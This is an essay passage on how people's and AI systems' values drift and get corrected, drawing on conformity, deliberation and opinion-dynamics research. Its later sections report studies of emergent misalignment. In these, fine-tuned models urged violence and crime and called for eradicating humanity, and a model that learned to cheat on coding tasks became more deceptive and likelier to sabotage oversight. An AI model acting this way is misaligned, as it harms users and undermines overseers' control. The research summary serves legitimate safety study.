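All three forms of correction usually pull people towards what those around them think or do, which can itself change. Suppose ten nurses start with identical values, and each month every nurse moves a tenth of the way towards the ward's average. If only Ben drifts, by 1 unit a month, the gap between him and the others settles at 10 units, as in the earlier equation, and his drift moves the ward's average by 0.1 units a month. If all ten drift by 1 unit a month in the same direction, no gap opens for anyone to correct, and after ten years the whole ward is 120 units from where it began.

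Social correction could therefore keep Ana's and Ben's values similar even if both change over time. Byrnes similarly thinks approval does nothing in particular to preserve existing desires. If Ana's friends admire people whose desires change over time, she will generally want hers to change too.

Staying close to the group does not mean having better values. Where most people accepted slavery, its early opponents stood out, so disapproval and punishment pushed them back towards the average.

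### Conduct and values

Social correction can change how a person behaves while he expects others to react without changing what he cares about. One sign that his values have changed too is that he keeps up the new behaviour when nobody could find out. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms by which people learn the rules around them, follow them and punish those who break them. Much of this seems to be automatic, but someone can follow a rule automatically without caring about what it protects.

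Fehr and Gächter's results allow a rough test of whether punishment changes values. Of the ten groups that stayed together, four played ten rounds with punishment and then ten without it, while six played in the opposite order. If punishment had taught the first four groups to care more about the common good, they should have given more in the rounds without it than the other six did. They gave 7.4 tokens on average, compared with 7.6 for the other six. With so few groups, the comparison could easily miss a modest effect. But in the sessions where the groups changed every round, contributions also fell as soon as punishment ended, and eight rounds later they averaged less than 2 tokens.

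That fall could have happened because the end of punishment changed what the students expected of each other, without changing their values. Many people are willing to contribute if others do, and stop when they expect others to stop, so the fall doesn't prove that the students had been selfish all along. The conformity experiments have a similar limitation. Franzen and Mader recorded what students said aloud in front of a group, so nobody knows how many changed their minds about trade unions.

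Years of approval may have a lasting effect on people that an afternoon of fines can't. Byrnes expects people to feel some reluctance to break a norm even when they are certain nobody will find out. He compares it to the anxiety of sitting on a box with a giant spider inside, even though the spider can't escape. But he also expects people to break norms more often when they are confident they will get away with it. To find out how much of the effect lasts, researchers would need to follow people after they had left the group whose approval they wanted, and question them in private.

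The difference between conduct and values matters because colleagues mostly see conduct. Suppose Ben stops caring about difficult patients but keeps treating them well because Ana would object if he didn't. She sees nothing to correct, so his values can keep drifting while his behaviour stays the same. His patients are fairly safe as long as Ana is around. If he later works nights alone, or becomes the manager she would have complained to, their treatment will depend on whatever values he has by then.

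## Argument, contact and institutions

Ana can also tell Ben why she thinks he is wrong. Disapproval gives him a reason to behave differently whether or not he agrees with her, but a successful argument changes his mind, so the change in his behaviour should last when he works alone. Argument also doesn't always favour the majority, since Ben may persuade the whole ward if he has the better case.

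### Reasoning with someone who disagrees

In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade each other and judge each other's arguments. To avoid being misled, listeners consider how far to trust a speaker and check what he says against what they already believe. A speaker who can't rely on trust can start from something the listener accepts and show that rejecting his conclusion would be inconsistent with it. If this theory is right, people should be one-sided when they build their own case and more demanding when they judge someone else's. In one experiment, mock jurors chose a verdict, and when they then saw a different one, nearly all of them could find arguments against it.

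The most striking evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised. Stafford's (2017) review of Mercier and Sperber's later book, *The Enigma of Reason*, describes a standard version. Four cards show E, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The correct answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people overlook the 7 and choose the 2, although nothing behind the 2 could break the rule.

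About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, but in the group experiments that Mercier and Sperber cite, 80% of answers were correct. Transcripts show that most members changed their minds only after someone convinced them that their first answer was wrong, so they weren't just deferring to whoever seemed cleverest. At a 10% success rate, a group of five has only a 41% chance of including someone who can solve the puzzle alone. Unless the participants were unusually good at logic, some groups must have found the correct answer even though no member started with it.

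This success may not extend to values. Anyone who understands the card puzzle can verify the answer, and Mercier and Sperber call the results for group tasks in general "very mixed". Ana can show Ben that he is wrong about how much neglected patients suffer, or that two of his opinions conflict. But if he accepts the facts, is consistent, and still cares less than she does, she has to find some other value they share and argue from that. Argument may therefore work least well when Ben's values have drifted furthest, because she then has the fewest shared values to argue from.

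### A weekend of deliberation

In September 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report the results of this experiment, America in One Room, in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* The organisers recruited a representative sample and divided it at random into groups of about 13. Each group read balanced arguments on 47 proposals, discussed them with a trained moderator, and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 in confidential questionnaires before and after the weekend. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions without attending.

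Democrats and Republicans began far apart on 26 of the proposals. On 20 of these, they either moved significantly closer together than in the control group or ended up on the same side. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%. In both cases the other party moved in the same direction, but less, which fits Coppock's finding that the same information rarely moves people in opposite directions. The published averages imply that the typical gap between the parties on the 26 proposals fell from about 3.9 points to about 3.0, so roughly three quarters of the disagreement remained.

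The gap narrowed even more between Democrats and Republicans who had started at opposite ends of the scale, from 10 points to about 6. Someone who has answered 0 or 10 can only move inwards, so some of this change was probably noise. But this gap narrowed significantly more than in the control group on all 26 proposals. Participants also rated the other party higher on a scale of warmth. Their ratings started at about 20 and rose by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans.

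The discussion seems to have mattered more than the reading. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received the information but didn't discuss it changed their opinions little or not at all. They think the format worked because participants heard the other side's arguments, had to give reasons, and never had to vote in front of their group. However, participants also learned facts, so some may have changed their policy opinions without changing their values. For example, a Democrat who turned against the bonds after hearing their cost may have cared about poor children as much as before.

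Most of the changes did not last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines the 26 ratings into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average score fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen back to 4.01 ten months later. Across all the issues, about a third of the average change remained, and even that seemed to disappear when the researchers compared participants with the control group. According to PolicyEd, participants' feelings about the other party had also mostly reverted after a year. The lasting effect was on political engagement. Participants who had taken little interest in politics were more likely than similar people in the control group to vote and to know who controlled Congress.

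This pattern resembles the one Kiley and Vaisey found in attitude surveys, where most changes were temporary and people returned to their settled views. Whatever pulls people back limits drift but also undoes corrections. If Ben has always been a little impatient with difficult patients, one good conversation with Ana may improve his attitude for only a month.

Shorter conversations have smaller effects. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues) combined eight American experiments with 6,139 participants. In six of them, canvassers went door to door talking to voters about transgender rights, immigration or abortion. The conversations moved attitudes by about 0.10 standard deviations on average, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to the 54th. This average slightly overstates the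 usual effect of canvassing because it leaves out one version of the conversation that had no effect. It also comes from the first survey after each conversation, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted.

The study mainly tested whether canvassers are more persuasive to people who resemble them. In a small survey, 80% of academics and campaigners expected a canvasser of the same race to be more persuasive. The measured advantage was 0.007 standard deviations, with a margin of error several times larger, and matching by age or gender made no meaningful difference either. People can apparently correct one another across social divisions, at least once they have started talking.

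### Averaging with colleagues

Colleagues talk to each other every day, so even small effects might add up. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this process in 1974. Each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of the group's present opinions:

*new opinion = sum of (weight on each person × that person's present opinion)*

Each person's weights add up to 1, and she usually gives some weight to her own opinion. Wolitzky's (2022) lecture slides, *The DeGroot Learning Model*, work through an example with three people. In this version they are Ana, Ben and the senior nurse Zoe, who disagree about what share of minor mistakes nurses should report. Ana thinks nurses should report all of them, and Ben and Zoe think none. Ana gives equal weight to all three opinions. Ben splits his weight equally between his own opinion and Ana's. Zoe gives three quarters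 of her weight to her own opinion and a quarter to Ben's.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Zoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 28% | 42% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 27% | 35% | 20% |
| Long run | 27% | 27% | 27% |

In the first round, Ana averages 100, 0 and 0 and gets 33, while Ben averages 0 and 100 and gets 50. Zoe doesn't change, because she and Ben both started at 0. She hears Ana's view only through Ben, a round later. From then on, the disagreement roughly halves each round, until all three settle on 3/11, or about 27%.

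The opinion they settle on depends on who listens to whom. Ana's starting opinion counts for 3/11 of the final one, and Ben's and Zoe's count for 4/11 each. If Ana had wanted to report nothing and the other two everything, they would have settled on reporting 73%.

In this model, a group comes to agree if everyone's opinion can reach everyone else, directly or through others, and at least one person gives some weight to her own opinion. These conditions are easy to meet, so the model predicts far more agreement than there is. Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, describe several changes that make lasting disagreement possible.

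In one variant, people always give some weight to their original opinion. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen give an example with four people who start at 25, 25, 75 and 85. The third never changes his mind, and the group ends at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Contact has reduced the range of opinion from 60 points to 15, but more conversation would not reduce it further. This variant seems closer to how real people behave, given how quickly the voters in Dallas went back to their old views.

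People may also listen less as they get older. If their willingness to listen fades too quickly, a disagreement can be permanent even if they never stop listening entirely. Suppose Ana's opinion is fixed and Ben moves half of the way towards it in the first year, a third of the remaining distance in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. The distance between them shrinks towards zero. If the fractions are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, he keeps moving towards her but never covers more than half of the original distance.

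### When people stop listening

Hegselmann and Krause most closely study a change called bounded confidence, in which people ignore opinions too far from their own. In each round, everyone moves to the average of their own opinion and all others within a fixed distance of it. Lorenz (2007) reports in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* that a second group of researchers independently introduced a similar model.

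Consider six people who start at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and listen to anyone no more than 1 unit away.

| Round | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.31 | 2.06 | 2.94 | 3.69 | 4.04 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.89 | 3.11 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

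The people at the ends move first, because they have neighbours on only one side. As they move inwards, they bunch up with the people next to them, and each bunch pulls on the person nearest the middle. By round 5, the third and fourth people are more than 1 unit apart and no longer listen to each other. The group has split permanently into two camps, although everyone started close enough to a neighbour to listen to them. Without the sixth person, the other five would all have ended up at 2.

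Hegselmann and Krause simulated 625 people with random starting opinions between 0 and 1. When people listened only to those within 0.01 of their own opinion, they ended with 38 separate opinions. With a limit of 0.15 they formed two camps, and with a limit of 0.25 they all agreed. Runs from different starting opinions gave broadly similar results. Contact can therefore reduce disagreement within each camp while making disagreement between camps permanent.

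This also changes the earlier example of drift with correction, in which Ben drifted by 1 unit a month and settled 10 units from the other nurses. If he and the others stopped listening to each other at a distance of 8 units, he would never settle. Once he passed 8 units, the gap would grow by 1 unit a month without limit. A small difference in tolerance would decide whether his values stayed slightly different from the others' or kept drifting away.

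These simulations assume that people ignore opinions far from their own, but the Dallas experiment suggests that they don't. Democrats and Republicans with opposite extreme opinions moved towards each other's views after talking in the same room, and those who had given the most extreme answers warmed to the other party at least as much as anyone else. Distance between opinions may matter mainly because it keeps people from having such conversations.

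### Like-minded groups

Outside organised events, people mostly discuss politics with others who share their views and live in similar circumstances, according to research that Fishkin and colleagues cite. They also tend to choose news they agree with. Many writers say social media companies make this sorting worse by showing people what they already like, though other researchers are sceptical.

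Talking to like-minded people can make opinions more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the law of group polarization and gives two explanations: people compare themselves with the group and adjust their positions to fit in, and the group has more arguments for the side it already favors. Suppose five nurses are inclined to think that their ward is too lenient with difficult patients. Each knows two reasons for being stricter that the others haven't heard, and all five know the same reason against it. After they share their reasons, each knows ten for being stricter and still only one against. Even if they all weigh these reasons fairly, they may become much more convinced that the ward is too lenient.

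Mercier and Sperber think Sunstein's law applies mainly to people who discuss something they already agree about, as juries and committees sometimes must. When group members disagree, discussion often brings them closer together. The Dallas results fit this view, because the organisers mixed the groups and supplied arguments for both sides. Exchanging reasons could therefore move Ben's views closer to his colleagues' or further away, depending on whether he spends his lunch breaks with Ana or with four people who share his complaints.

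### Shared judgments of what is acceptable

People with very different values also live together without persuading each other. In a 2025 talk summarised in ICML's *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that societies don't get people to behave well by giving them all the same preferences. They classify behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, through formal and informal processes that she calls institutions, and get people to act accordingly. (ICML is a machine-learning conference, and Hadfield was criticising attempts to align AI systems by collecting and averaging individual preferences. One of her alternatives is to have juries oversee how AI models behave.)

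Suppose Ben comes to think that asking patients for consent is a waste of time. The law still requires him to ask. If a confused patient refuses a drug and nobody is sure whether the refusal counts, a court can decide, and its decision will guide nurses who would have decided differently. If Ben ignores the rule, his profession's disciplinary board can stop him from working as a nurse. Ana and Ben can follow the same rule without agreeing on why consent matters, or even whether it does, as long as they know what other people will treat as a violation.

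People also learn what to punish from a shared public judgment. The students in Herrmann and colleagues' experiments had to decide this for themselves, and they punished generous people more in countries where the rule of law was weak. This is consistent with Hadfield's account, although institutions and norms of cooperation may both depend on something else. Hadfield argues for her account in the talk but doesn't test it.

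Rules of this kind affect only the people who would otherwise break them. Suppose ten nurses, left to themselves, would spend 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 minutes with a difficult patient. If the hospital requires at least 8 minutes, only the three nurses with the shortest visits have to change what they do. The shortest visit is now four times as long, but the nurses may care about their patients no more than before. Living under a rule for years might change what people value, but the rule can work even if their values stay the same.

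Institutions can change conduct without changing values, so whoever controls them has a lot of power. If a faction that cares little about consent took over the disciplinary board, nurses across the country might start treating patients differently within months, even if few had changed their minds. Nurses who objected might then lose their jobs.

The averaging model offers a rough parallel. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, study large groups in which everyone starts with an independent, imperfect estimate of the truth. They prove that opinions converge to the truth only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero as the group grows. A group that gets too much attention can prevent opinions from converging to the truth.

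A group that gives even a little weight to someone who never changes his mind can end up adopting his opinion. Suppose that in each round a thousand nurses give 99% of their weight to the group's average opinion and 1% to a manager whose opinion is fixed. Each round removes 1% of the distance between the nurses and the manager. After 100 rounds 37% of it remains, and after 500 less than 1%. The nurses would agree with each other throughout, so nobody comparing one nurse with another would notice that anything had gone wrong.

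### Conduct, outliers and the spread of values

Argument, contact and institutions probably limit conduct more than values. A law can stop Ben from treating patients without consent even if every attempt to persuade him has failed, as long as somebody can see what he does and has the power to stop him. They also seem to affect people at the extremes most. Rules apply to the nurses who would otherwise do least for their patients, and in Dallas the largest gaps between people shrank the most.

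It is much less certain that argument, contact and shared institutions reduce the overall spread of values. People in the same country share laws and courts, and are more likely to meet and argue with each other than with foreigners. Yet in the World Values Survey, disagreement rose within some countries and fell within others. If shared institutions and everyday contact reliably made people's values more alike, disagreement should have fallen in most countries, unless something else was making their values diverge just as strongly.

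People's values drift apart, but people usually live with their differences under rules that limit what any one person can do about them. Even if Ana's values ended up as far from Ben's as from the AI's, her gap with the AI would be more dangerous if the AI had more power than Ben or was harder for other people to restrain.

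## How AI systems update, measured against people

Whether Ana's AI drifts away from her depends first on how it learns. Everything Ana reads, hears and practises changes her one brain a little, whereas a language model can change through several separate channels, which its developers can use or switch off independently. The model therefore has several update rules, and each must be compared with human learning separately.

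### The channels

| Channel | What goes in | What changes | How long it lasts | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | A vast amount of text | The weights | Until further training | Upbringing and schooling |
| Fine-tuning | Chosen examples of good answers | The weights | Until further training | Vocational training |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores for the model's own answers | The weights | Until further training | Praise and punishment |
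| In-context update | Text the model is reading | Its answers only | While the text stays in front of it | Keeping a conversation in mind |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier conversations | A file outside the model | Until someone edits or deletes it | A diary |

In pre-training, the model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. A training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable:

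*loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)*

*new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss*

The slope is how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases, and the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each step. The loss is 2.3 if the model gave the right token a 10% chance, and 0.7 if it gave it a 50% chance. This calculation has no step for deciding whether to believe the text. Ana can read a dishonest article and reject it, whereas training on the article makes the model more likely to write one like it, though the model may also learn that such articles come from unreliable sources. Pre-training mostly creates a model's starting beliefs and values, so it counts as drift only across a company's successive models.

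Fine-tuning applies the same calculation to a much smaller set of examples that developers choose. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The effect of the fines in Fehr and Gächter's experiments disappeared almost as soon as the fines ended, but what a model learns from a grader is stored in its weights, so it can persist after the grader is gone.

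An in-context update disappears completely when someone deletes the text, whereas nobody can make Ana un-read an argument, though she may forget it. Stored memory affects answers through the same in-context rule, but the software that chooses which notes to save and retrieve also becomes part of how the system learns. A person who couldn't form new memories and relied on a diary would be in a similar position.

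### Models playing people

Most of the 2026 comparisons tell a model to play a particular person and check whether its answers change as that person's did. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs. Participants answered on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments on the topic, and answered again. Six models then played each participant, given the same comments and a description of the participant that included their first answer.

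Five of the six models showed no significant overall lean, but they missed individual participants' second answers by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points, depending on the model. People often kept their first answer and occasionally changed it a lot, while the models changed more often and in smaller steps. Pohl and colleagues also cite an advice-taking experiment in which models moved towards advice far more readily than people did.

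The models could barely predict which comments a given participant would find convincing. The rank correlation between their rankings and the participants' was between −0.04 and 0.02. Participants disagreed about the comments, but each model tended to rank the same ones highly whichever participant it was simulating. The reply to the worry about Ana's AI depends on variety among people, which the models reproduced much less well than the average.

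Some models' responses also depended on wording that made little difference to people. Half of the participants saw each statement in a reversed form. People's support for a basic income fell by about 0.4 points whichever form they saw. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash role-played the participants, support fell by 0.54 points if the statement favoured a basic income and by 0.05 if the statement opposed one.

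*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) separates the direction of an update from its size. Its human data came from 522 participants who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Of these, 244 saw the headlines with an AI-generated credibility label, such as "Unverified", and 278 saw them without one. No participant rated headlines under both conditions, so the study compares groups rather than tracking individuals.

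Hoq and Weninger calculated the difference in average rating between the two groups for 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label. They did the same for three models playing the participants. The correlation with the human differences was 0.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 0.85 for Google's Gemma 2 and 0.72 for a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2. The models' ratings therefore tended to move in the same cases and the same direction as people's.

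The size of the effect was less consistent. Setting aside variation due to other measured factors, the label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, 0.1% in Gemma's and 17% in Llama's. Llama's figure may exaggerate the label's effect, because its ratings did not depend on whether a headline suited the participant's politics. When other factors cause less variation, the label accounts for a larger share even if it shifts the ratings no further. Still, the overall pattern resembles the one among people, who mostly update in the same direction but by different amounts.

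Models may also conform more than people. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) had 12 freely downloadable models play the roles of 341 people from an earlier experiment on immigration and on oil and fuel. In each of three rounds, people had rated a statement from 0 to 4, seen how others rated it, and then had the chance to change their own rating, which gave 1,023 cases in total. The researchers measured conformity by correlating how far a person's first rating was from the others' average with how far the person then moved towards it.

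That correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and reached 0.55 for one of them. For the remaining model, it was about zero. Some of the correlation would appear even without any influence, because someone who happens to give an unusually high first rating will tend to give a lower one next time, which usually brings them closer to the others. But that is true of both people and models, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference.

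All three studies test how well models play people. A model that plays Ben badly may still update sensibly when it isn't playing anyone, and playing him well doesn't mean it has acquired his rule. The models also needed a lot of help. When Pohl and colleagues withheld participants' real first answers and had the models guess them from age, personality and so on, all six failed to reproduce the second answers. Habits that a model shows whoever it is playing are better evidence about the model itself. Even these may come partly from the instructions, because a model told it may change its answer could take that as a hint that it should.

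### What models answer for themselves

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for their own judgments on a puzzle that 294 people had answered in an earlier study. Each model gave 420 responses. In the puzzle, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model gives the probability that the man is the doctor, is told that one of the two recently performed surgery, and gives a new probability. It also estimates the share of doctors and the share of nurses who perform surgery, so the researchers can calculate the new probability that Bayes's rule requires from the model's own numbers.

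People and models both came close to Bayes's rule. But people's answers tended to allow that some nurses perform surgery, while the models put the share at exactly 0% in at least 99% of responses. If no nurse ever operates, the probability that the doctor operated must be 100%. The models didn't always draw that conclusion from their own estimates. Claude answered 100% all 210 times when it estimated the shares first, but its typical answer was 95% when it estimated them last. GPT-4o's answers also depended heavily on the order of the questions, and people's answers depended on it less.

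In another experiment, each model gave 840 responses evaluating "Person X", who had learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models had just estimated similar probabilities themselves, about a pilot and a flight attendant. On scales from 1 to 7 for how fair, just, accurate and intelligent the statement was, the median ratings were 3 to 4 from people, 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude. Claude gave the lowest possible fairness rating every time. In a related test, people condemned Person X less when the job was butcher or construction worker, but the models' judgments were about as harsh as before.

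Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models condemned someone for the kind of reasoning they had just used. The charge is weaker than it looks, because a model's estimate that nurses never operate implies that both surgeons are certainly doctors, which makes Person X wrong by that estimate. This doesn't explain why the ratings were so harsh. Of all the results in the 2026 comparisons, these ratings come closest to measuring values. The models reacted in the same direction as people, but more strongly and with less variety. Both models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may react differently.

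In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had six models act as the court in real trials from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The models received the evidence in three batches, and after each batch they estimated the probability of guilt and gave a verdict. When the models had no instructions on how to update, the larger models' beliefs were moderately correlated with estimates from Bayes's rule. But the models convicted more often when the prosecution's strongest evidence came first than when it came last. The order of the evidence should not affect a Bayesian's final verdict.

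The researchers then told the models to follow other rules, including the formula Buser and colleagues fitted to Danish students, which has separate weights for old beliefs and new evidence. The larger models mostly changed their behaviour as the formulas predict. For example, after a first batch that favoured the prosecution, GPT-5 convicted 87% of defendants when told to be Bayesian and 26% when told to mix the Bayesian answer with a fixed reference belief. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, did not follow the rules reliably.

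A few lines of instructions can make a large model much more or less conservative, which makes it harder to say what the model's own updating rule is. The Danish students' conservatism was at least partly stable. Ben could pretend to be more open-minded than he is, but he would probably find it tiring to keep up for years. The instructions an AI system's developer puts at the start of every conversation are part of how the system updates.

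Cheng and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to make three small models better at following such formulas. They rewarded a model according to how close its stated belief was to the one the formula required:

*reward = 1 − |stated belief − required belief|*

After 500 training steps, the models' average error fell by 26.5% on versions of the formulas with more extreme settings than those in training. In the earlier notation *s′ = U(s, e)*, a weight update can change *U* as well as *s*, so a model tested on how it responds to arguments may respond differently after its next round of training. Education can also change *U* in people, but seldom as quickly.

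### Narrow training with broad effects

Updating a model's weights by training it on a narrow task can make it behave badly on a wide range of others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money, told users to electrocute themselves, and called for the eradication of humanity. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was flawed but the request presented it as educational.

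Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that the effect did not require training on code. At OpenAI, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each field's wrong answers produced the effect. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for ways to make quick money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers to the same kinds of question did not produce the effect, and subtle errors produced slightly more of it than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning also produced it in another OpenAI model, even though a grader only scored the model's answers and gave it no examples to copy.

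More realistic training had weaker effects. In a study by Wang and colleagues, a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Training on human-written text caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the resulting model was slightly incoherent.

How often a model misbehaves depends heavily on how researchers prompt it. In Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, a version of the open model Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave harmful but coherent answers 4.5% of the time on Betley's eight questions. The study also scored answers to about 2,000 prompts from real chatbot users on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil). Four models trained on flawed code averaged 28. The original models averaged 50 when told to be evil,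 and 17 when shown eight examples of evil answers instead.

A single rate of misbehaviour can also hide what has changed. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. To avoid counting ordinary learning as emergent misalignment, the researchers left out test questions in the same field as the training data. They also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers seem to cause the effect rather than fine-tuning itself.

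### Why the damage spreads

Wang and colleagues think fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned to imitate in pre-training. They looked for features, patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, and found one they call a "toxic persona". It was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Some misaligned models that reasoned in writing before answering described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona.

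Another explanation is that the model learns from the intention its answers imply. Giving insecure code to someone who asked for an example of it is helpful, while slipping the same code into an unsuspecting person's program is malicious. This would explain why the educational version of the training data did no damage. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could infer from malicious answers that it is playing a malicious character.

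Li and colleagues prefer a less human explanation. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity as it read the training prompts and 822 test questions. The closer the activity for a test question was to the average for the training prompts, the more evil the model's answer was after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer of each model, so the correlation for single questions would be weaker. On this view, the model has learned to give bad answers to prompts like the ones it trained on, and more prompts resemble those than a person would expect.

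They also found that models told to be evil showed no such decline with distance on average, and took this as further evidence against a general evil character. But the models varied widely. In one, evil fell with distance nearly as steeply as after fine-tuning, and in another it rose just as steeply. Better evidence comes from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the internal direction associated with its own misalignment cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction taken from a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. If both kinds of training had strengthened the same character, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

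A character that appears mainly in situations like those in its training would fit much of both sets of results. Domingues and colleagues think the question is still open, because each explanation rests on different models, data and training methods.

The effect may also be less stable than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues removed it from a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes similar experiments in which a few good examples appeared to realign a model almost at once, but much of the apparent improvement came from a difference in answer length. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

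### Whether people learn like this

Training people to harm strangers to see how else the training changes them would be unethical, so a human comparison has to rely on analogy. Suppose Ana's manager orders her to cut her visits short and record them as full ones. After a year of this, she may find it easier to lie to her sister, perhaps because she has started to think of herself as a liar. A nurse who demonstrates the same false records in a training course probably wouldn't change in this way. This is roughly the pattern of the original experiment, including its educational control.

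Ana's sister, her other colleagues and the honest work she does alongside the falsified records also give her reasons to keep thinking of herself as honest. Betley's model trained only on flawed code. Wang and colleagues found that when they mixed correct answers into the training data, the amount of misalignment depended on the share of incorrect answers. So part of the difference between Ana and the model may come from their experiences rather than their update rules.

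Other results are harder to match in people. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Changing the format reduced misalignment by about half on average across the datasets they tested. The tone of a lesson affects people too, but it would be odd if bad advice about blood donation corrupted Ana only half as much when she wrote it as code.

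In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too. A person would not become dishonest by copying out a dishonest colleague's lists of numbers, and no kind of human learning seems to work this way.

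### Inside or outside the human spread

Models' in-context updates mostly fall within the human range. Models usually move in the same direction as people, and the better ones move by similar amounts on average. They conform more than the average person, but many individuals probably conform as much as the typical model. The order of evidence unduly influences people too, though it affects some models more.

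The models' answers are more uniform than people's, but 420 answers from Claude are more like one person answering 420 times than like 420 people. Variety among people is therefore better compared with variety among different models, and the few models that researchers have compared differ in responsiveness. Uniformity in a widely used model is still remarkable, because it is closer to every nurse on a ward condemning Person X in the same words than to one nurse always doing so.

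None of these studies tests stored memory over time. Since memory works through text the model reads, its effect on any one answer should resemble human updating about as closely as other in-context updates do. The accumulated effect over months could still be unusual, because a mistaken note can reappear word for word in every conversation until somebody deletes it.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning fall outside the human spread in at least one respect, because they can change a model's answers about right and wrong using material that wouldn't affect a person's. Training on the numbers is the clearest case. Training on flawed code is more debatable, since falsifying records might change Ana's values in a similar way. Nobody has measured changes in models and people on the same scale, so it is uncertain whether those in models are larger than the largest ones in people. Pre-training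 can't be placed inside or outside the human spread, because a model starts with random weights and learns from a vast amount of text before it has any values to change, and no person learns that way.

How twenty years of reading affects Ana's AI depends heavily on how it learns from the books. If it keeps them as notes and looks things up, it will probably respond to them much as an agreeable colleague would. If its developer trains it on them, tests of how it responds to arguments are little help in predicting how its values will change.

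## Whether AI learning is different in kind

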